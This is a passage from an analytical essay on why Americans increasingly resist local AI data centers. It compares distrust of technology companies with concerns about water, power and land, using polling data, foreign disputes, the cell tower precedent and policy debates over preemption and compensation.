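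The strongest evidence that distrust explains the resistance is from the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters. When asked about a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. When the same data center came with AI safety guardrails, opposition fell to 38% and support rose to 47%. These guardrails do nothing about noise or water use, so they should have made no difference if people cared only about local effects.

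The institute favors stronger AI rules, and the question's wording favors that position. "No AI-specific rules" makes the first offer sound reckless, and "guardrails" may suggest protection against whatever the respondent fears, including a higher bill. In an earlier poll, reported in Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), respondents opposed data centers that run on fossil fuels by 16 points and supported those that run on clean energy by 25 points.

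Net support rose by 45 points when the AI Policy Institute's poll added AI rules and by 41 points when Climate Power's poll switched to clean power. Each sponsor found a large effect for the policy it campaigns for. People probably become more supportive of a data center whenever a pollster improves the offer. A fair test would need to add an improvement that nobody campaigns for, such as a new park, to see how much of the effect remains.

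Such results are also easy to misread. Masley at first reported that learning about recycled water had raised support by 31 points. He withdrew the claim after a reader noticed that 31% was the share of people who had become more favorable, not the increase in support.

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked those who did not support a local data center how much money it would take to change their minds. The median price was $10,000. Some said no amount would be enough, as one would expect from people who objected on principle. The rest seem to regard a data center as a burden that money could offset, though the payment was hypothetical and naming a figure committed them to nothing.

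### Trust fell first

Timing is the hardest problem for Elijah. Technology companies' reputation fell mostly between 2015 and 2019, yet in August 2025 voters were still evenly split on having a data center nearby. Opposition then rose about 33 points in a year. Distrust that was already six years old cannot explain why opposition rose when it did.

Annenberg's two surveys show the same pattern over a shorter period. Local opposition rose 12 points while expectations of AI hardly changed. Those expectations are not the same as trust in AI companies. But a surge of anger at the companies would probably have increased demand for regulating them, and the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

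Trust in the companies did fall further that year, when Gallup recorded a 9-point rise in the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them. This could have contributed to the opposition, but the opposition could also have lowered trust, since people angry about a data center or an electricity bill had a new reason to lose confidence in the companies responsible.

Distrust also doesn't easily explain the trend among Republicans, who became more confident in AI companies between 2024 and 2026 while Democrats became less so. If trust were the main influence, Republican support for data centers should have risen. But in Change Research's polls, Republican support for building them nationally fell from 56% in December 2025 to about 50% in April 2026. Support fell further among Democrats, from 33% to 23% or 24%. Distrust may account for some of that difference between the parties,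 but it doesn't explain why support fell in both.

Masley's explanation also has a timing problem. The stories he lists began appearing in 2023, but voters were still evenly split in August 2025. His explanation works only if the building boom suddenly made those stories relevant. Elijah can likewise argue that distrust built up slowly and mattered only once a developer arrived and asked for something.

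### How distrust could make local costs believable

Few people can check how much water a planned data center will use or how it will affect the grid, so residents have to decide whether to believe the developer or its critics. Distrust is likely to influence that choice. In a study of students by Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000), people who trusted those in charge of a hazard thought it less risky, but only for hazards they knew little about. Most Americans say they know little about data centers.

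Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of people distrust technology companies. When told that a data center will raise their bills, 80% of the people who distrust the companies believe it, compared with 40% of everyone else, and everyone who believes it opposes the project. In the first year half the population hears the claim, and opposition is 32%. By the second year everyone has heard it, and opposition is 64%, even though nobody's trust has changed.

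In this example, all the opponents would sincerely tell Gallup that they were worried about bills. Milltown would find that people who distrust the companies are twice as likely to object as other people (80% against 40%). Annenberg would find opposition rising while attitudes stayed the same. The real surveys show all of these patterns, and commentators on each side have used them to argue that the other is wrong.

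If nobody distrusted the companies, opposition in the second year would be 40% instead of 64%, so distrust would account for 24 of the 64 points. But the whole increase from the first year would come from the spread of the claim about bills. It makes sense to ask separately why opposition is so high and why it rose.

On the available evidence, news about costs and the arrival of projects probably explain most of the rise in resistance. Distrust probably raises the overall level of resistance and makes people harder to reassure, though nobody has measured by how much. It may matter most once a developer begins to make promises. Masley comes close to this view in *Data centers and low social trust*, where he rejects the common assumption that big global institutions are always less trustworthy than small local ones and says he trusts many technology companies more than many local businesses.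 Readers who do not share that trust will find his figures on water less reassuring than he does.

Even this combined account does not show that the distrust came from the internet. A resident could distrust a developer because of Facebook, because the county kept the project secret, or because a coal company once broke a promise to the town. Only in the first case would the history of internet platforms help explain the response to AI.

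### Which study would settle it?

Researchers have randomly varied a project's owner in experiments, but not yet in a way that tests whether distrust of technology companies explains the resistance. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports an experiment in Germany that described data centers with different features, including the operator's nationality. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. In Pennsylvania, both residents and local officials were less willing to support foreign-owned energy projects, according to *Public and local policymaker preferences for large-scale energy project characteristics*.

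People therefore care who owns a building when everything else about it stays the same. But Germans may be wary of American operators because of American politics, and Pennsylvanians also dislike foreign ownership of a power plant, so neither study isolates distrust of technology companies.

An American version could describe the same data center to everyone but randomly name its owner as Meta, an unfamiliar developer or a state university. It would also tell half of each group that the owner had guaranteed that local electricity bills would not rise, and ask whether they believed the guarantee. If only local costs matter, the owner's name should not affect support. If distrust works by making promises hard to believe, the guarantee should increase support much more when it comes from the university than when it comes from Meta.

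The groups would have to be much larger than Virginia's. The researchers would need about 1,600 people per owner to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two owners. Comparing three owners would take about 4,800 people, fewer than Milltown surveyed, and comparing guarantees would take more.

That experiment could show that Meta's name reduces support for a data center, but not that people's own experience with platforms is the reason. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people about their experiences online and their views on data centers. They would record who had lost personal data in a breach or had a child get into trouble on Instagram, and how much each person trusted banks and government. They would then interview everyone again as developers proposed data centers near some of them. If people with bad experiences were more opposed than equally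 distrustful neighbors without them, that would be good evidence that the internet is part of the cause.

Pew could attempt a rough version now because it surveys a standing panel of adults, and some longer-serving members answered questions about social media companies years before anyone asked them about data centers.

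## Do other countries show the same pattern?

People in Warsaw and São Paulo use Google and Facebook much as people in Ohio do. If using these platforms were enough to make people resist data centers, resistance should appear in most countries where people use them.

The test is rough because people can have very different experiences of the same platforms. Cambridge Analytica, for example, worked mainly on American campaigns. Many Indians and Nigerians first went online with a cheap phone in the 2010s, and may associate Google and WhatsApp with services they had never had before. China can't be used for the test because its government blocks Google and Facebook.

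### Do people elsewhere want data centers?

Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries before August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Support for building more data centers was lowest in the United States, at 26%. It was about a third in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria (TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*). Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the resistance "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment".

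The gap between Americans and western Europeans is about 7 points, while the gap between western Europeans and Indians is more than 30. These figures don't show how many people were opposed and how many had no opinion.

Australians and Americans support new data centers at similar rates. In July 2026 the market research firm Conjointly surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, using the same questions. In Australia, 27% supported new data centers nationally and 20% supported them in their own neighborhoods, compared with 25% and 21% in the United States. These differences are well within the margin of error.

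The European polls conflict. The polling firm Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Among Americans, 63% said a data center next door would be bad news. The share in the European countries was between a third and a half as large, or roughly 21% to 32%, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

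Palstra (2026), in *Homes first, data centres last*, reports much more hostility in a YouGov poll of seven European countries that November. In Ireland, 68% of people opposed government plans to triple the number of data centers, as did 64% in Britain and 55% in France. Opponents also outnumbered supporters in Spain, Italy and Poland, while Germany was evenly split.

The difference in wording makes the conflict worse, since people usually oppose something "next door" more than something "in the country". The most likely explanation is that many Europeans have not made up their minds. In five of Mandate's countries, 41% to 45% of people were neutral or undecided about AI's merits, and a word like "tripling" easily sways people without firm views. People vs Big Tech, a coalition that campaigns for tighter rules on big tech companies, commissioned the YouGov poll. The poll also asked people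 to rank homes, local industry and data centers for connection to the grid, and few people would put a data center ahead of homes.

One of its results does bear on distrust of the companies. In every country, 60% to 80% of respondents wanted limits on Big Tech companies owning data centers. Some of that support may come from wariness of foreign firms, since most of the companies are American. Edelman (2026) found that 63% of Germans trusted companies based in Germany, while on average only 34% trusted those based in a given foreign country.

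Europeans were worried about data centers before the American backlash of 2026. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe* (2025) reports that most people polled in October 2025 wanted rules to limit the effects of new data centers on energy and water. Beyond Fossil Fuels, too, is a campaign group.

### Trust in technology and AI companies

The table compares six of the countries in Public First's survey. The first column is Edelman's average for trust in business, government, the media and charities. The second is the share of people who trust ChatGPT minus the share who distrust it, from Morning Consult polling in Laughlin (2026), *The AI Trust Report*. The third comes from a 2025 Ipsos survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI.

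| Country | Trust in institutions | Net trust in ChatGPT | Trust own government to regulate AI | Support more data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 72% | +80 | not asked | 74% |
| India | 74% | +73 | 65% | 65% |
| Germany | 44% | +22 | 49% | about a third |
| France | 42% | +20 | 42% | about a third |
| Britain | 44% | +11 | 39% | about a third |
| United States | 47% | +18 | 31% | 26% |

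Indians and Nigerians are more trusting in every column, so their trust in ChatGPT may have little to do with AI. Among the four rich countries, trust in ChatGPT does not correspond to support for data centers. The British trust ChatGPT less than Americans do but are more likely to want data centers.

Canada (+3), Australia (+7) and Britain have some of the lowest scores of the 28 countries, but the Netherlands (+10), Sweden (+11) and Russia (+13), where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, are also below the United States. The scores therefore only partly support Laughlin's conclusion that distrust of AI is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. The trend is clearer, as net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia in the year to April 2026 and rose in most of the other countries with a reported trend, including Britain.

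The United States is usually contrasted with China. In Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Trust in technology companies was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China in 2026, according to Jones. But Americans also trust their institutions 33 points less than the Chinese do, so they do not seem to judge technology companies unusually harshly. In 2025, the gap was 40 points for AI and 30 points for institutions, so about 10 points of the AI gap may be specific to AI.

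Japan is a better test of whether using platforms makes people distrust them. The Japanese have used Google for about as long as Americans have, and Japan had the lowest general trust of Edelman's 28 countries, at 38%. Yet Google Search is the most trusted of all the brands that Morning Consult tracks there, ahead of Toyota and Panasonic.

Heavy internet use does not seem to turn people against AI either. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of adults in South Korea were, and it is one of the most connected countries in the world. In Greece, 20% of adults who were online almost constantly were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of those online less often. Age explains some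 of this gap, since young Greeks are online more and worry less about AI.

### How far to trust the rankings

Answers about trust mean different things under different political systems. Jones links China's high scores to tight control of information and limits on the press. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize companies or officials to a stranger. Edelman did not ask several of its questions in China.

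Online surveys have another weakness in poorer countries, where the people who join panels tend to be richer and live in cities. Stanford HAI warns of this in the Nigerian sample of a separate survey of workers. The same problem probably affects some of the other Nigerian figures. If Public First used an online panel, these include its finding that 74% of Nigerian respondents want more data centers.

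Poushter and colleagues avoided this problem by interviewing people by phone or in person in most countries. They still found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the Ipsos survey. Online panels therefore don't fully explain Indian optimism, though people may give more polite answers in person.

American results vary a lot with the wording of the question. In the spring of 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country it surveyed. Within the same few weeks, Pew found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, twice the share of Greeks who trusted Greece, which Ipsos did not survey, to do so. A 10-point gap between two countries in different polls is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in trust.

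### Four disputes outside the United States

People in other countries were already opposing data centers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so those disputes cannot have begun as protests against the AI boom.

**Ireland.** In February 2015 Apple announced an €850 million data center near Athenry, in County Galway. The national planning board approved it in August 2016, but a few objectors challenged the approval in court over the data center's energy use and environmental effects. A large crowd of residents marched in support of Apple that November, months after the European Commission had ordered the company to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. Apple won in court but dropped the project in May 2018, blaming the delays.

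The later argument in Ireland was about electricity. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether an area had spare capacity before connecting a data center, which in practice stopped most new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new policy requiring large data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand. Campaigners objected to emissions and the risk of blackouts, regardless of who owned the data centers.

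**The Netherlands.** In December 2021 the town council of Zeewolde voted 11 to 8 for a Meta data center on 166 hectares (410 acres) of farmland. Residents objected to losing the land and to one company using so much of the country's wind power. They also resented that officials had not said at first who the company was. In March 2022 a local party that had opposed the project came first in the council elections, and the Dutch Senate asked the government not to sell Meta the state-owned part of the site. Meta withdrew that July.

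The Zeewolde dispute most resembles the American ones, because the company itself was part of the argument. National critics asked why Dutch wind farms should power Facebook, and the company's name probably helped turn a planning dispute into national news. But the government responded with a temporary ban on very large data centers in most of the country, whoever owned them.

**Chile.** Google planned a second data center near Santiago, in the district of Cerrillos, that could have drawn 169 liters of groundwater a second. Central Chile had been in drought for about a decade, and residents began organizing against the project in 2019. Regulators approved it in 2020, but in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to take account of climate change. That September, Google said it would start over with an air-cooled design. Neighbors objected mainly to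 the water use, and many of them would presumably have objected to a bottling plant that used as much.

**Uruguay.** Google's original design for a data center in Canelones, near Montevideo, would have used 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day. The figure became public in 2023 after a researcher sued the environment ministry for it. That year a severe drought left the capital's tap water salty, and protesters used the slogan "It's not drought, it's plunder" against large water users in general, including farming and forestry companies. Google switched to air cooling, won approval and announced in August 2024 that construction had begun on the project, which would cost more than $850 million.

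In three of the four countries, opponents talked almost entirely about water, power or land. In Uruguay, design changes addressed much of the complaint, which suggests that distrust of Google was not the main obstacle.

### Why do countries differ?

Privacy law does not explain much of the difference in trust between countries. The European Union has protected personal data more strictly than the United States since the 1990s and tightened its rules in 2018, but trust varies widely among its members. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. The Dutch also trust ChatGPT less than Americans do, despite having stronger privacy law.

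Low trust in government fits the American case better, since people who doubt that officials will control a company have more reason to stop it from building. But in the Ipsos survey, only 32% of Japanese and 33% of Hungarians trusted their governments to regulate AI, almost as few as in the United States. Mandate's poll included Hungary, and no European country in it came close to the American level of objection to a nearby data center.

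Economic hopes probably explain most of the difference between rich and poorer countries. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI reports, more than 60% of Nigerians, Indians and Mexicans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected the opposite. In Public First's survey, two-thirds of data center supporters cited economic benefits.

People can worry about the environment and still hold these hopes. Ipsos (2026) notes that people in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia are among the most worried about environmental disaster, but are also especially willing to say that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental harm. But hopes about jobs cannot explain why Americans differ from Germans, and based on those hopes we would expect as much resistance in Canada as in the United States.

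Countries also differ in how many data centers people live with. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* counts 5,427 in the United States and 449 in China, which is about 50 times as many per person. Ireland has more than 80 for about 5.4 million people, roughly the American rate, and it had the strongest opposition of the seven countries in YouGov's poll. This pattern favors the local-cost explanation. It also makes Nigerian enthusiasm less informative, since few Nigerians have had to decide whether they want a data center next door.

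Electricity prices are a weaker explanation. German households pay more than twice as much per unit as American ones, yet Germans were the least opposed in YouGov's poll. People may react more to a rising bill than to a high one. In all seven countries, more than four in five people wanted decision-makers to protect families from higher bills, so worry about bills is common even in countries where opposition to data centers is uncommon.

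Siting rules mostly affect whether opposition stops a project, as they do in Texas and Michigan. In Ireland, a few objectors could delay Apple for years through appeals. In China, as GZERO Media points out, the one-party system makes it very hard to organize against a data center, so a lack of protests there is weak evidence of what people think.

Media coverage could explain why Australians, Britons and Irish people resemble Americans, since they read many of the same stories in the same language. Researchers could test this in New Brunswick, Canada, where English and French speakers have the same provincial government and mostly the same power company. If English speakers there were much more hostile to data centers than French speakers, the news they read would be a likely reason.

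Politics also matters, in a way that experience with social media alone doesn't easily explain. Public First attributes much of the American difference to Democrats. In Mandate's survey, as many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, while most progressive voters in Spain, Poland and Hungary gave positive or neutral answers. Yet left-leaning Spaniards have also spent years on Facebook and Instagram, and 65% of all Spaniards now use a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans.

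## Will the resistance last, or give way as people's doubts about the internet did?

Americans never stopped doubting internet companies. Most were already uneasy about their personal data in 2000, and Gallup's measure of confidence in large technology companies reached its lowest point in 2026. Over those years the share of adults who go online rose from about half to more than nine in ten. Congress did little to restrain the companies. Apart from the children's privacy law of 1998 and the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, the main federal laws were a 2024 act ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and a 2025 act requiring platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent.

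People kept their doubts about the internet but lost most of their willingness to act on them. If resistance to data centers takes the same course, people will keep telling pollsters that they object, and companies will keep building.

FXBG Advance's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, an article about a February 2026 poll, predicts that support for data centers among people over 50 will rise as the middle-aged grow older. But the UVA National Security Institute found intense opposition among young adults in June, so the generation after them may be no more supportive. Opinion could still change, because Kennedy found that many Americans were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them even after views had worsened.

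Virginia is the best place to check whether familiarity with data centers reduces resistance to them, and so far it has not. Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia have lived beside data centers for many years and still resist new ones. In 2023, 61% of Virginia voters favored tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs. The Spokesman-Review reports that 37% do now.

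### Leaving and complaining

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, offers a useful way to compare the two cases. People who are unhappy with a company or institution can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Their choice depends on how difficult or expensive each is and whether anyone has to listen. Exit can weaken voice because the customers who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, tend to leave first. Hirschman thought a lazy monopoly might be glad to see them go.

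For unhappy Facebook users, quitting meant losing touch with the friends who stayed. Complaining seldom changed anything, because users have no vote at Meta and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes. Many people changed a few settings and carried on, some of them in what Draper and Turow call digital resignation.

A resident who dislikes a planned data center can leave only by moving house, possibly at a loss. Complaining may take only an evening at a public hearing, and it can work because a handful of officials decide. The county supervisors near Tucson voted 3 to 2 to sell the land for Project Blue, so one changed vote would have stopped the sale. Hirschman's distinction between leaving and complaining is therefore another reason to expect more protests against data centers than boycotts of apps.

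A data center is also more visible than an app. Neighbors drive past it and may hear its cooling fans and see the new power lines, while most of the people who use the AI models inside live somewhere else. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the economic benefits come mainly during construction. A search engine is useful every day, which gives its users a continuing reason to overlook their doubts. Once construction ends, a data center's neighbors have fewer such reasons, apart from the tax it pays. Residents of Loudoun County protested even though the county collects a great deal of that tax.

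### What happened with cell towers

Cell towers are the closest physical precedent for data centers. They were the visible part of a network that people liked, but residents crowded into hearings in the 1990s to oppose them. Many feared the radio waves would make them ill. Others disliked the look of the towers or expected them to lower the value of their homes. Some towns temporarily banned new towers just as phone companies were trying to build national networks.

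Congress responded with Section 704 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left zoning to local governments but limited how they could use it. A town could not favor one phone company over a competitor offering similar service, or use its rules to keep mobile service out altogether. It had to decide within a reasonable time and justify any refusal in writing, with substantial evidence. Most importantly, no state or local government could refuse a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions met the FCC's limits. Courts took environmental effects to include effects on health. A company that was refused could sue within 30 days and ask for a quick ruling.

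Towns still won some cases. In 1996 a federal judge let the city of Medina, Washington, pause new cell tower permits for six months. Two years later an appeals court upheld Virginia Beach's refusal of two cell towers on church land, reasoning that a council may give weight to its residents' opposition. Towns had much less success with health objections. In 2003 a federal judge ruled that Carlsbad, California, could not rely on falling property values either, if they would fall because of fear of radiation.

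By the wireless industry's count, the United States had about 30,000 cell sites at the end of 1996, more than 100,000 four years later and about 250,000 by 2010. Section 704 probably sped this up, though nobody can say by how much, because demand was also growing quickly. Mobile subscriptions rose from 44 million to 109 million between 1996 and 2000. A town that turned away every tower would have had poor reception, so many people who opposed a tower also wanted the signal it would provide.

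5G mobile networks revived the dispute. Some 5G signals travel only a short distance, so companies wanted to put many small antennas on street lights and utility poles, often close to bedrooms. In 2018 the FCC gave local governments 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one that needed a new pole. It also treated yearly fees above about $270 per antenna as suspect. Cities sued, and in 2020 an appeals court upheld most of the order but struck down its limits on local rules about how antennas look.

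The fear of radiation had not gone away. Residents raised it again at hearings on 5G, although officials could not lawfully act on it, and cities such as Mill Valley, California, restricted the antennas in residential areas on other grounds. In Britain, people set fire to dozens of phone masts in 2020 after a false rumor linked 5G to Covid-19. The following year, an American appeals court ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained why it was keeping the exposure limits it set in 1996. Congress had made local governments rely on those limits, so opponents could fairly complain about the FCC's weak explanation.

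Even so, 5G spread. T-Mobile said in 2023 that its network reached about 330 million people. Pre-emption got the antennas built without persuading the people who objected to them.

Section 704 would be hard to copy for data centers. It took away one reason for refusing a cell tower and left the rest of zoning alone. Opponents of data centers mostly complain about water, noise, land and electricity, and the first three are ordinary zoning concerns. A law that stopped counties from considering them would leave the counties with little to decide. No federal agency sets limits on data center noise or water use that could replace local judgment, as the FCC's radio limits did for towers. And residents of a county that refuses every data center can still use chatbots, while a town without a cell tower would have worse phone service.

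### Who is trying to overrule local governments?

States have the clearest power to override a local refusal, since counties and cities get their authority from the state. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, describes a 2025 West Virginia law that reduced local governments' zoning and regulatory powers over data centers and microgrids, the small private power systems that can supply them. The same law gives much of the property tax from these projects to the state instead of the county, which leaves local officials with less reason to agree to them. Residents of Tucker County, where a company plans a large gas-fired complex, organized anyway and challenged its state air pollution permit.

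Few states seem eager to follow. New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. In Texas, Hood County officials dropped a proposed six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to step in, but Governor Abbott ordered a statewide halt to permits later that year. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had welcomed data centers but then held back permits and tax exemptions and accused "predatory developers" of steamrolling local officials (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*). Governors have little to gain from forcing a town to accept a data center when three-quarters of voters would not want one themselves.

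Some developers have challenged local decisions in court. In September 2025, Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a campus meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the refusal unlawfully excluded a legitimate use of land, and the township settled within weeks. Related Digital agreed to limits on the project and about $14 million for local causes such as farmland preservation and fire departments, and construction of the $16 billion campus went ahead over many residents' objections. A small township can rarely afford to fight a company of that size, even if it might win. Developers have also sued Chatham County, North Carolina, over its zoning decision. In June 2026, Mural still described both suits as attempts to overturn local decisions, though the Saline suit had in practice already succeeded.

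Some projects can avoid a local fight over approval. Goochland County, Virginia, created a technology zone in advance so that projects there would not each face one, and the US Navy has invited companies to bid for sites on its bases, where county zoning has little force. Opponents have also found other ways to block projects. In April 2026 the water utility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped all new commitments of water and sewer service to data centers for a year. This blocked a project that did not need a rezoning vote from the utility but did need its water.

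The Ypsilanti project belongs to the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, which gives some residents another reason to object, but the case shows that a data center can meet serious resistance even when no technology company owns it.

The better-known federal proposals concern state laws on AI itself. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override them. He told the advisers to leave state laws on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general reforms to permitting. By December 2026 Congress had not enacted a general override of state AI laws. A law like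 the one Trump requested would still let counties refuse data centers, and might encourage them to, because people who could no longer get rules on AI from their state could still turn to the zoning board.

### Where the buildings go

Opponents who cannot stop construction may still be able to move it. *Digital Footprints*, by Vasundhara Kaul and Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, examines how data centers are spread across American counties. Grossmann (2026) interviewed both researchers in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*. Kaul and Schiff found that counties with larger non-white populations had significantly more data centers than counties with similar total population, available land, existing environmental conditions and state tax policy. The results on local economic conditions were less clear.

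Their explanation is that powerful communities push harms onto those with less power to object. This fits Gallup's finding that opposition differs little by race or income, since a county can end up with more data centers than its neighbors even if its residents don't want them more.

The study does not show that companies chose these counties because of who lived there. Northern Virginia is racially diverse and very rich, and companies first went there for its internet exchange point. Most existing data centers were also built before the recent opposition. A better test would compare the sites companies chose before 2025 with those they have chosen since. If organized towns are now turning projects away, a larger share of new sites should be in places where few people attend hearings.

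### What might buy consent

Companies have tried promising to cover their costs. In 2026, large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to secure their own power so that households would not pay for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. By July, the Republican governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri had joined. *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (Salo, 2026) describes the pledge as a promise to pay a fair share of energy, water and grid costs. In June, members of Congress also introduced a Ratepayer Protection Act that would make the largest electricity users pay in full for the grid upgrades they need.

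The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that 56% of voters supported the pledge and 14% opposed it, but 61% wanted Congress to make it binding and only 15% thought the voluntary version was enough. Internet companies asked for similar trust on privacy in the 1990s. Voters may remember that, or they may prefer a law to a promise from anyone.

A pledge about electricity bills may also miss people's main concern. In Harvard's survey, quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support for data centers, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Opposition in Heatmap's polls kept rising through the spring and summer of 2026, while the pledge was in the news.

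More generous offers from developers seem to win more support, at least in polls. In a survey reported in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026), three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset costs instead of raising them, though some of them might still be opposed. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that promises to pay electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm also weakened support for statewide moratoriums.

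Support for local AI data centers rose when the pollster David Shor named a specific benefit. In January 2026, 31% of voters supported a new AI data center in their community and 44% opposed it. When the question added a 10% cut in property taxes, 59% were in favor and 18% against, a 54-point swing in net support, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026).

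In a June 2026 survey, the UVA National Security Institute asked the 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data center to imagine a tech company negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for every resident. It then asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said more than $1 million.

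Supporters were about a fifth of the sample, so if every non-supporter who named $10,000 or less kept their word, a rebate of that size would raise support to nearly 60%. The researchers calculate that it would cost $240 million in a county of median size, which implies about 24,000 residents. The $240 million is 3% of the cost of the $8 billion campus planned for Janesville, Wisconsin. Paying every resident is affordable only in counties with few people. In the county around Tucson, which has more than a million people, the same rebate would have cost over $10 billion, almost three times what the developer of Project Blue promised to invest.

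The two surveys are hard to reconcile. A typical American homeowner pays roughly $3,000 a year in property tax, so Shor's 10% cut is worth about $300 a year and would take over 30 years to reach $10,000. People seem to accept much less when a pollster offers a particular deal than when they have to name a figure. They may name a high figure because they are bargaining, or because the question is strange. Neither answer predicts well how they would vote.

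The price also rose with income. The median was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000, $25,000 for those earning $75,000 to $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more. If companies had to pay for consent, it would be cheapest in poor, thinly populated counties. Residents there would get something, which many communities don't now, but payments would push data centers further toward people with less money.

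The institute's researchers then looked at what people would like a company to spend its money on. They randomly assigned respondents to four conditions and asked for their views before and after, according to the UVA National Security Institute. Measuring each person twice makes it easier to detect a small change, though some people will shift their answer because they sense that the researchers expect it. The design can rank investments such as schools, parks or roads by how much they move opinion, if those were among the options tested, but it can't be used to find out whether residents would believe the company was going to pay.

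Residents have more reason to believe a contract. CSIS's *Powering Innovation* recommends community benefits agreements, in which a developer commits to specific local benefits in return for support. Saline Township's settlement was similar, but the township signed it after a lawsuit.

Information alone is unlikely to end the resistance. In December 2025 the Caltech researchers surveyed 2,247 registered voters and told all of them how much water and electricity one Microsoft data center had used in a month. A third also learned that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses, and another third got a similar comparison for electricity. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% of every group were opposed (Clark and Halsey, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*).

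### Does opposition limit construction, or does the grid?

Clark and Halsey argue that local approval is a minor problem for the largest companies, which prefer to expand campuses they already have and whose main difficulty is connecting to the power grid. Small developers looking for new sites suffer most from opposition. Clark and Halsey made this argument in February 2026, before opposition reached three-quarters, so it may understate the problem. But construction starts were still growing fast that October, and Wood Mackenzie had also blamed the grid for the slowdown in new plans.

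Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies want to build 10 gigawatts of data centers in a region and the grid can connect only 4 gigawatts in the next few years. If opponents block 3 gigawatts, the remaining 7 still exceed what the grid can connect, so companies build as much as they would have without opposition. Opponents have changed where the data centers go, and perhaps which companies build them. They would reduce the total only by blocking more than 6 gigawatts.

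If this is roughly right, the number of canceled projects can double while construction keeps growing, as happened in 2026, and resistance could matter much more later. As utilities build more power plants and lines, local approval becomes the tighter limit, and many of the new plants and lines will need local or state approval themselves. The two limits already affect each other. A crowded grid raises prices, which makes people angrier, and a company that brings its own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection gives the neighbors air pollution and noise to complain about.

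### Two lessons from the same history

Politicians have drawn opposite conclusions about AI policy from the history of the internet. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before the harms arrived. Two years later, the Republican Ted Cruz proposed modeling AI policy on the approach that Congress and President Clinton took to the internet in the 1990s, which he credited for America's lead over Europe in technology.

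Supporters of early regulation can point to privacy, where the government kept waiting to act. Their weakest claim is that early rules would have spared the companies public hostility, since Europe has had stricter privacy laws for three decades without reliably gaining more trust. Supporters of light regulation can point to the services that Americans still value. But in 1997 there were few giant internet companies for the public to be suspicious of. Waldman argues that today's technology executives damaged themselves by appearing at Trump's second inauguration and courting him afterwards, so leaving the industry alone in 2026 looks to many people like a favor.

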